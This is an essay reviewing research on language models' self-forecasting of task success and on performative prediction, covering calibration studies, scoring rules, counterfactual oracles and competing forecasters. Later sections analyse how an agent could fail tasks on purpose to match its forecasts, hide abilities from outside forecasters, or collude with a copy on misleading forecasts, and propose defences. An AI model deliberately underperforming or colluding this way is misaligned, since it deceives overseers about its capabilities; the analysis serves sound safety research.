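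Only some models learned from failure. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though its discrimination hadn't improved. Like the model in the ten-task example, it earned more by using the information it already had to be more selective. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also learned to earn much more. But every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%, even after it had seen itself fail about half the time.

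The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities, and Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that the stated numbers reflect the confidence the models act on. But each model had to write its probability and decision on the same line, which weakens this evidence because the model may have matched its decision to the number it had just written.

The job offers also didn't test whether a model could predict how its own performance would differ from other models'. For most of the models, Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all of the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore have made perfect decisions by identifying which tasks are hard for AI in general.

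### Do predictions improve during the task?

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 actions for each. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they learned more about each problem, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

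The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they later solved and slowly on problems they later failed. A user could therefore have learned more from the early estimates than from the late ones.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model attempted each problem, and another copy estimated the chance of success from the task description, the unfinished work or the finished code. The table shows the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

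| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After finishing | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
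| After finishing, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

An efficient forecaster's average estimate shouldn't drift, but Claude's fell from 64% to 17% and then jumped back to 61% when the code was finished. The three-quarter mark is the only point in the table where a model was underconfident. Between the first and last checkpoints, Claude's confidence also fell slightly more on the problems it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

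Claude's confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work to estimate its chances of success, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of the model to inspect the work, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. If so, the estimates depend at least as much on how we ask as on what has happened in the task.

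*Last Step Matters* (2026), which covers 15 combinations of models and benchmarks, concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure when agents do long research tasks. It also notes that agents often abandon one line of search for another. Early doubts may therefore concern an approach that the agent later drops.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that pooling the predictions an agent makes at every step of its tasks into one score mixes real foresight with the length and difficulty of the tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at easy tasks in five steps and fails at hard ones after 50. It starts every task with the same confidence and lowers it by one point at every step. The pooled AUROC is 0.95, because every estimate after step five comes from a failure. But at each of the first five steps, the agent is equally confident about both kinds of task, so the AUROC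 at each of those steps is 0.5, no better than chance. We should therefore compare tasks at the same step.

### Confidence in finished work

Kaddour and colleagues report in their abstract that Gemini predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. The 77% is Gemini's average estimate after the code was finished. Its estimates before starting were even less accurate, averaging 99%.

All three models' predictions had a higher AUROC when made before the work began than when made after an ordinary review of the finished code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewer's confidence. The difference in AUROC is tentative because, with 100 problems, the 95% interval for GPT's advance predictions runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The three models also worked on the same problems, so their results aren't independent.

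Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting review found that another part of the program would still drop the new data and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. However, GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad code, but chance could explain the difference.

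Even the probabilities from the bug-hunting reviews were less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The best score for any of the three models, before or after the work, was 0.26.

AI systems may predict their own failures better when asked about something other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then give seven ratings from 1 to 10, including their confidence, effort, ability and understanding, and how pleasant the task was. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) for proprietary models and 8.9 points for open ones.

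These averages exaggerate the benefit somewhat. The researchers picked the best of the seven ratings after seeing the results, and confidence was one of the seven, so the gain could never be negative. But effort was the best rating often enough, and improved predictions enough when combined with confidence, that luck is an unlikely explanation. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks. Ability and confidence worked better on factual recall questions, which makes sense because people and models can both recall a wrong fact without effort.

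Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort ratings were better calibrated than confidence. I give this result less weight because a model that rates its effort at 3 out of 10 hasn't predicted a 70% chance of success, so the result depends on how the researchers turned ratings into probabilities.

In a smaller test, the models considered these qualities first and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 28.2% of the hard questions when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of those it answered, or 35.2% if it first considered its confidence and 39.4% if it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to 53.0%, because it didn't act on the useful information in its ratings and answered most of the questions it would get wrong.

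### Predicting a whole test score

Averaging a model's predictions for individual tasks gives a forecast of its overall score. By this measure, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study overestimated their scores by 35, 77 and 37 points before starting the tasks. Leading models solve between 23% and 44% of SWE-bench Pro, according to the same paper. Guessing the midpoint of this range for every model would have given errors of at most 12 points.

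Researchers can also ask a model directly to predict its overall score. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave four models descriptions of 31 prediction problems, such as which flights would be late or which patients had diabetes. They asked each model to predict the AUROC it would achieve on each problem. GPT-4o's predictions correlated somewhat with its results, but the three smaller models' predictions did not.

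Ren and colleagues used a method that worked better. They had the model answer about a thousand cases per problem and measured how widely its answers varied, without checking whether any were right. For GPT-4o, this spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUROC between problems. A model that can't distinguish one patient from another tends to give them all about the same risk, so a narrow spread suggests poor performance. The models tested are now old, but the method would be worth trying on newer ones because it doesn't require a model to assess itself.

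### Can recalibration and training fix the problem?

The simplest remedy is to adjust the model's predictions without changing the model. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a two-parameter adjustment, to GPT's ordinary reviews, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. This result is suspiciously good, because on 100 new problems even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average error of about 0.04 by chance. The researchers probably fitted and tested the correction on the same problems. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected predictions must also lie mostly near 35%, so they would be calibrated but would hardly help anyone decide which code to check.

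Improving discrimination requires changing the model itself. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose between solving a question and passing it to a stronger system. Prompting alone had not been enough. On 490 mathematics questions, every model they tested without this training, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 models, chose to attempt more questions than it could answer correctly.

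The researchers first had each model attempt every training question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on 30% of its attempts would pass it 83% of the time. For multiple-choice science questions, three attempts had to be right. The model then practised making the choice before answering, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when its choice matched the label. Because the labels were fixed before training, the model couldn't earn a reward by failing on purpose.

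Training a model to assess its own ability can damage that ability. Self-assessment scores alone would not reveal this, because a model that could no longer solve any mathematics problems and declined to answer any would score perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore measured each model's ability again after training. Models trained only to reproduce the correct labels kept an average of 34% of their mathematical ability, while those trained by reinforcement learning kept all of it.

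Reinforcement learning also made the models better at recognising which questions were solvable and which were not. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the two equally, the six models scored 0.49 to 0.74 in mathematics before training and 0.75 to 0.89 afterwards. The gains in science were smaller, and for the largest model two simpler training methods did better.

One version of a 4-billion-parameter model, which had learned from a stronger model's explanations, attempted 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%. It looked almost perfectly calibrated, but only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a question were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every question. The reinforcement-learning version made the right choice 87.8% of the time.

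The smallest model got 60% of the mathematics questions right on its own. When it passed the 96 questions it had chosen to a much larger model, the combined accuracy was 73%, compared with 65% when the same number of questions was chosen at random.

The gains partly carried over to new kinds of task. On 722 Python problems, the smallest model's score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 after training only on mathematics, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.41 to 0.63 after training only on science. But the models trained on other subjects still chose to attempt 83% to 92% of the problems, while a single attempt succeeded only 57% to 68% of the time. Discrimination carried over better than calibration, as Kadavath and colleagues had also found four years earlier.

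Recalibration also has to be updated for new models. If a model succeeded half as often as it predicted, halving its predictions would correct them, but the same correction would make a much better successor underconfident. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and comparable results for models released since the middle of the year are hard to find. The latest models may not be as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro, but the mixed trends in the older data give no reason to assume that overconfidence has disappeared.

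### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model can predict many of its failures just by recognising difficult tasks, as a teacher can predict which exam questions most pupils will get wrong. To show self-knowledge, it should predict its own results better than another model can from the same evidence.

In *Looking Inward*, a 2025 conference paper, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained one model to predict features of its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples of what the first had done. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, even after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. However, the method failed on more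 complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in training. The researchers also tested predictions of what a model would do, not of whether it would succeed.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald disputed the broader conclusion the same year. They asked models about grammar and likely next words, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models computed internally. A model's replies did not match its own probabilities any better than they matched those of a very similar model. The disagreement is largely about which other model to use for comparison. A model may easily predict itself better than a differently built model can, but doing better than a very similar model is much harder.

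Yang and colleagues tested whether their trained models had self-knowledge, using the success rates of OLMoE, a model from another developer, to measure how hard each Python problem was. A trained model's choices had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate when OLMoE's was held constant, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's when its own was held constant. The choices therefore reflected more than general difficulty. But the test didn't compare the trained models with another forecaster, because OLMoE made no predictions. The success rates of a larger model from the same family would also probably have been a better measure of which problems were hard for the trained model.

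In a more direct comparison in Kaddour and colleagues' data, GPT and Gemini reviewed each other's code as well as their own. Both had an AUROC of 0.55 on GPT's code, while on Gemini's code, Gemini had 0.57 and GPT had 0.39. This might suggest that Gemini has an advantage in judging its own code, but 25 problems are far too few to tell.

A better test would show both the subject model and an outside model the subject's results on several hundred earlier tasks, then ask each for the probability that the subject will succeed on each new task. Since both see the same results, any advantage the subject has must come from something the outsider lacks. An encompassing regression, which regresses outcomes on both forecasts, could then show whether the self-forecast adds information to the outsider's. If it adds nothing, people choosing which jobs to give an agent could rely on the outsider, at least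 once the agent has a record. Self-forecasts could still be useful for a newly released model without a record, so the test should also be run without past results.

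## What methods work when the forecaster can change the outcome?

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event's probability. That is a fair approximation for most questions, since one more forecast of an election, for example, changes very little. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) discuss the problem only in a footnote in *AIA Forecaster*, although they expect markets to become harder to predict once many people use AI forecasters.

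The approximation can fail in two ways. The first is that other people may react to the announcement. If a respected forecaster says that AI will soon do most programming, investors may supply the money that makes it happen. If she warns that an AI agent will break into companies' computers, the companies may prevent it. A developer's public goal can have a similar effect. A forecast is called performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event.

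The forecaster may also perform the task itself. An AI agent that gives itself a 70% chance of fixing a bug can affect the result through how much effort it puts into the fix, even if nobody else sees the forecast.

### Why ordinary scoring fails

Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability p, people react in a way that makes the event's true probability

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The forecaster's only self-consistent forecast is 50%, which makes the true probability 50% as well. If she forecasts p and the true probability is then q, her expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which here simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

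| Announced | True probability | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only self-consistent forecast gets the worst expected score. By exaggerating, the forecaster makes the event easier to predict, which raises her expected score more than the inaccuracy lowers it. She exaggerates less under the logarithmic score, but her best reports are still about 16% and 84% when the true probabilities are about 30% and 70%.

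The problem is worse when the forecaster performs the task. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each task in a set. Its expected Brier score is 0.21 if it forecasts 70% and does its best, but a perfect 0 if it forecasts 0% and fails on purpose. Today's models usually overestimate their chances, which suggests they aren't using this strategy. But researchers have observed language models underperforming on purpose in several experiments, mostly ones designed to give the models a reason to.

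A good track record can't rule out that a forecaster changed outcomes to match its forecasts. An agent could forecast a 100% chance of success on tasks it is certain to solve and 0% on all the others, then deliberately fail those others. Its calibration and discrimination would both be perfect. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes even though no efficient test can distinguish their forecasts from the truth.

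### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges high interest to a borrower it considers risky, which makes default more likely. They distinguish two standards for a predictive model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss once we count its own influence on outcomes. A performatively stable model is the best one for the outcomes it produces, so retraining it on those outcomes wouldn't change it. In the example above, 0% and 100% are optimal but only 50% is stable.

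Retraining can lead to a stable forecast. Suppose a forecaster announces 100% and the event happens 80% of the time. If she then announces 80%, it happens 68% of the time. Repeating this gives 61%, and so on towards 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape and the model's influence on outcomes is weak enough. Without these conditions, it may never converge.

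A forecaster trained this way gets no direct reward for steering the outcome, but it could still learn to do so. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a model might learn to search for high-scoring predictions, or that selection among many models could favour those that influence events. For example, a developer who trains a hundred forecasters and keeps the one with the best score may end up with one that exaggerates.

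*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under any smooth proper scoring rule, and given fairly mild assumptions about how people react to forecasts, the report with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%. Under the Brier score, the gap between that report and the true probability is at most the report's distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of the forecast's influence. Suppose a forecast of p makes the true probability q = 0.6 + 0.2p. The self-consistent forecast is 75%, but the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 83%, which makes the true probability 77%.

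For yes/no questions, we can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as we like if we know a limit on the forecaster's influence. The rule penalizes errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the gap to one percentage point in the original example, an exponential rule would have to penalize a small error near 67% about 22,000 times as much as the same error near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has such uneven penalties. A model trained with one might learn to be accurate only where the penalties are large.

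With three or more outcomes, such as which of three companies will have the best model, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In 948 random simulated cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average gap was equivalent to moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. We can't infer from these toy cases how large the gap would be in practice.

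*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of expert prediction and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome. But according to Oesterheld and colleagues, the paper covers only yes/no events and particular forms of influence.

Even a self-consistent forecast may do harm. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, because the forecast influences whether readers withdraw their money. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so it gives the newspaper no incentive to choose 10%, even though that forecast makes a run much less likely.

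The other remedies change who sees the forecast, what the forecaster is asked or what it is rewarded for. Researchers have tried a few of them on language models, mostly for other purposes. Only mathematical proofs and small simulations support the rest.

### Hiding some forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. A random draw occasionally hides the system's answer from everyone. An automatic judge waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

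R = I × S

where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if it wasn't. Nobody reads the answers that count, so the system can't raise its reward by influencing readers.

One experiment used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted amount. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error on unpublished predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong because it was predicting what companies would earn if no prediction were published.

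For warnings, we often want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. For example, an AI system might forecast a 30% chance of a break-in if nobody reads its answer, and a company could then act on the warning to prevent the break-in. This kind of forecast is less useful to someone who wants to know when a capability will arrive given that investors have read the forecast.

The method also has drawbacks. If it hides 2% of the answers, a system that answers 500 questions a year gets only about ten scores, and its users go without those ten answers. They can't ask a second copy either, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second copy's answer. The automatic judge must also be safe from manipulation. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's planning model. Users then lose no answers,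 but the forecasts are only as good as the system's model of a world without those answers.

Hiding the answer from other people doesn't help if the forecaster performs the task, because it knows what it said.

### Separating the forecaster from the performer

One copy of a model can make the forecast while another does the task without access to that forecast, so the second copy can't deliberately fail to match it. Kaddour and colleagues set up their coding study this way, although they were measuring overconfidence.

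But the performing copy may be able to guess the forecast. If a developer rewards both copies when the forecast is accurate, each could work out that forecasting 0% and then failing gives a perfect score, and do its part without communicating with the other. The developer should therefore reward the performing copy only for success.

Rewarding the forecasting and performing copies separately may not be enough if training changes a model they share. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four language models on records of their own behaviour. The models could learn to predict the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. Nothing suggests that the models did this strategically. Still, a safer design would train a separate forecasting model and leave the performing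 model unchanged.

Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss collusion between two oracles whose short answers might be harmless separately but dangerous together. They propose scoring and shutting down the first oracle before starting the second. We can't do that when one copy of a model forecasts another copy's performance on a task, because we can't score the forecast until the task is finished. We could instead obtain forecasts for only some tasks, chosen at random, and not tell the performing copy which ones. If it deliberately failed tasks to match forecasts, it would then also fail tasks that have no forecast, where failing can't improve the forecaster's score.

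### Randomising disclosure

We can also measure how much a forecast changes the outcome by having the forecaster record its forecasts, then tossing a coin to decide whether to publish each one. Any systematic difference in outcomes between published and unpublished forecasts must come from publication. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) defines a "deployment effect" that compares a world where a predictive system is in use with one where it isn't. It notes that Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves out the world without the system.

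Comparing average outcomes with and without publication can miss the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose each event has a 50% chance of happening if no forecast is published, and publishing a forecast p changes that chance to q = 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecaster who says 100% half the time and 0% the other half will move the true probabilities to 80% and 20%, but the average will still be 50%. We should therefore compare published and unpublished forecasts separately at each level of p. About 36 questions per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80%, but detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would need nearly 400 per group.

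If we know how people react to forecasts, we can find and announce a self-consistent one, meaning one that is still accurate after people react to it. Another method is to randomise which forecasts are published. But a company may be unwilling to withhold a warning of a serious incident for the sake of an experiment, and nobody can randomise forecasts of a single event such as the arrival of AGI. Unpublished forecasts can also leak.

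When an agent performs the task itself, we can randomly assign tasks to three groups: no forecast, an unrewarded forecast and a forecast rewarded for accuracy. If the success rate is lower only in the rewarded group, the reward is the likely cause. If it is lower in both forecast groups, making a forecast may itself distract the agent. The experiment would cost little to run on language models, but published examples are hard to find.

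### Forecasting the result of each action

When people act on a forecast, every possible answer to the question may be wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In this simplified example, there are always few cases with distancing and many without it. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. A conditional forecast, "many cases without distancing, few with it", is correct whatever the officials do.

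Conditional forecasts solve the problem only if the stated action covers every way the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a company asks how many incidents to expect if it adds safeguards. A pessimistic forecast could still affect how many safeguards it adds. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast has no remaining influence on the outcome.

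Scoring can still reward a dishonest forecast, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010. Suppose a company can repair a fault in its AI model by method A, which has a 50% chance of working, or method B, which has a 25% chance. The company will use the method with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the company uses A. If she says that A has only a 20% chance but is honest about B, the company uses B and her expected score improves to 0.1875. Her false forecast for A is not tested because the company doesn't use A, and the company's chance of success is halved.

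One solution is for the company to choose between the methods at random, with known probabilities, and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the method it used. Her expected total then depends equally on both forecasts, however likely the company is to choose each method. But the company must sometimes use a method it thinks is worse, which is unacceptable if the worse option could be catastrophic. And if it uses B only 1% of the time, each score for B is multiplied by 100, so luck has a large effect on her total.

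Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the calibration error, which the forecaster can't reduce by making the event more predictable. If she says f for an event that we can repeat n times under the same conditions, and it happens in a fraction r of the trials, they estimate the error as

(f − r)² − r(1 − r) ÷ (n − 1)

The subtraction removes the average error added by chance. For example, if she says 80% and the event happens in six of ten trials, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.24/9, or about 0.013. When q = 0.2 + 0.6p, the expected estimate is zero if she announces 50% and 0.04 if she announces 0% or 100%, so her best choice is the honest forecast of 50%.

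This method could suit AI systems, because we can run an agent many times on the same task. But an agent that predicts a 0% chance of success and always fails has a calibration error of zero, so the method works only when the forecaster doesn't control the task. Boeken and colleagues tested their estimators on synthetic data, not on language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI systems on conditional questions didn't examine whether the scoring gave the systems a reason to mislead.

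### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes having at least two forecasters answer each conditional question, then subtracting the average of the others' scores from each forecaster's own. The resulting scores always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the company towards a more predictable action, the others benefit just as much, so she gains nothing.

Suppose two forecasters know the true chances for methods A and B, and the company believes the more optimistic forecast for each method. If A's true chance is 50% and one forecaster says 20% while the other says 50%, the company still uses A. The forecaster who said 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.34, which is 0.09 worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25.

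Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, this system leads the company to choose the best action and the forecasters to give honest forecasts for that action. No other type of scoring rule can do this unless it treats some outcomes as better than others.

The subtraction also repairs the example in which q = 0.2 + 0.6p, if people react to the average of two forecasts. The difference between the two expected Brier scores is

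(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)²

because q(1 − q) is the same for both and cancels. The first forecaster then does best by saying 50%, whatever the second one says.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained to compete became more accurate across all the actions. Networks trained only for accuracy did better on whichever action was chosen, but their forecasts for the other actions got worse and their users made worse decisions. Competitive training also reversed manipulation that a network had already learned.

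This is still far from showing that the method works for language models. Real forecasters have different information, and Hudson's proofs don't cover that case. Two copies of the same model could also agree to give the same misleading forecast. Each would score zero, as if both had been honest, so they could pursue some other shared aim without lowering their scores.

Competition between forecasters makes the problem worse if one of them performs the task. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success if it tries, and an outsider forecasts 70%. The agent could forecast 0% and fail on purpose, which would give it a Brier score of 0 and the outsider a worse score of 0.49. The competition would therefore reward the agent for failing when others expect it to succeed.

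### Rewarding success as well as accuracy

We can make deliberate failure unprofitable by paying the agent to succeed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, describes a training method in which a language model answers a question and states its confidence p. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (p − y)²

If the model can answer correctly with probability c and reports c, its expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c², which is 0.49 for a model with a 70% chance. If it deliberately answers wrong and reports 0%, its reward is 0, so it should always try.

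The size of the reward for success relative to the calibration penalty matters. If success earned w points instead of one, trying would be worthwhile only when w is greater than 1 − c. With w at 0.2, the model would score better by deliberately failing every question on which its chance of success was below 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty should also have a limit, as the Brier score does. With a logarithmic penalty in natural units, a model with a 50% chance of success would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, if it tried, so it would score better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

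Damani and colleagues report that their method substantially improved calibration while accuracy remained high, even on kinds of questions absent from the training data. Ordinary training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse. This is the best-tested remedy on language models, but the experiments measured calibration and don't show that the reward would stop a model that had some other reason to fail. It would be useful to train one copy of a model on this reward and another on forecast accuracy alone, then check whether the second began to fail tasks it used to solve.

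Boeken and colleagues prove a similar result for forecasters who advise on decisions. The forecaster is rewarded according to how good the resulting outcome is, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action more rewarding for the forecaster. If success is worth one point, methods A and B differ by 0.25 points, so the bonus must be less than that. The company therefore has to know roughly how much its options differ and state how much it values each outcome.

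A developer may not want to train a model to succeed at dangerous tasks. The developer could instead reward success during a test without training on the results, but this only affects performance if the model already tends to pursue such rewards.

### Comparing with an outside forecaster

The developer can also take the forecast from a system that doesn't perform the task. This would make the forecast less accurate if models had a lot of information about themselves that outsiders couldn't get, but Blandfort and Pawar found little sign of that. They measured how 12 versions of language models behaved in nine evaluations, including one that tested how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared several ways of predicting which situations would produce more of each behaviour.

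Given records of their own past behaviour, the models made predictions that had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. A different model given the same records achieved 0.28. When the models were given the exact test questions, their behaviour had a correlation of 0.24 with their own self-forecasts and 0.35 with the average of the other models' self-forecasts. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

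None of these correlations is high, and most of the evaluations measured behaviour rather than success at a task. But one measured ability in different subjects, where the correlation was 0.62 for the other models' average and 0.43 for self-forecasts. For now, developers would lose little accuracy by relying on an outside forecaster.

An outsider's forecast can also help detect deliberate failure. Suppose the outsider gives an agent an 80% chance on each of 50 tasks, and the agent gives itself 0% and fails them all. Either the outsider has badly misjudged the tasks or the agent isn't trying. Rewarding the agent for success on similar tasks could help distinguish these explanations, since a sudden improvement would suggest that it already had the ability. The outsider should not tell the agent its forecast, because knowing it could affect the result.

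However, the outsider learns from the agent's record, so if the agent has hidden an ability from the beginning, the outsider will also predict failure and the two forecasts will agree.
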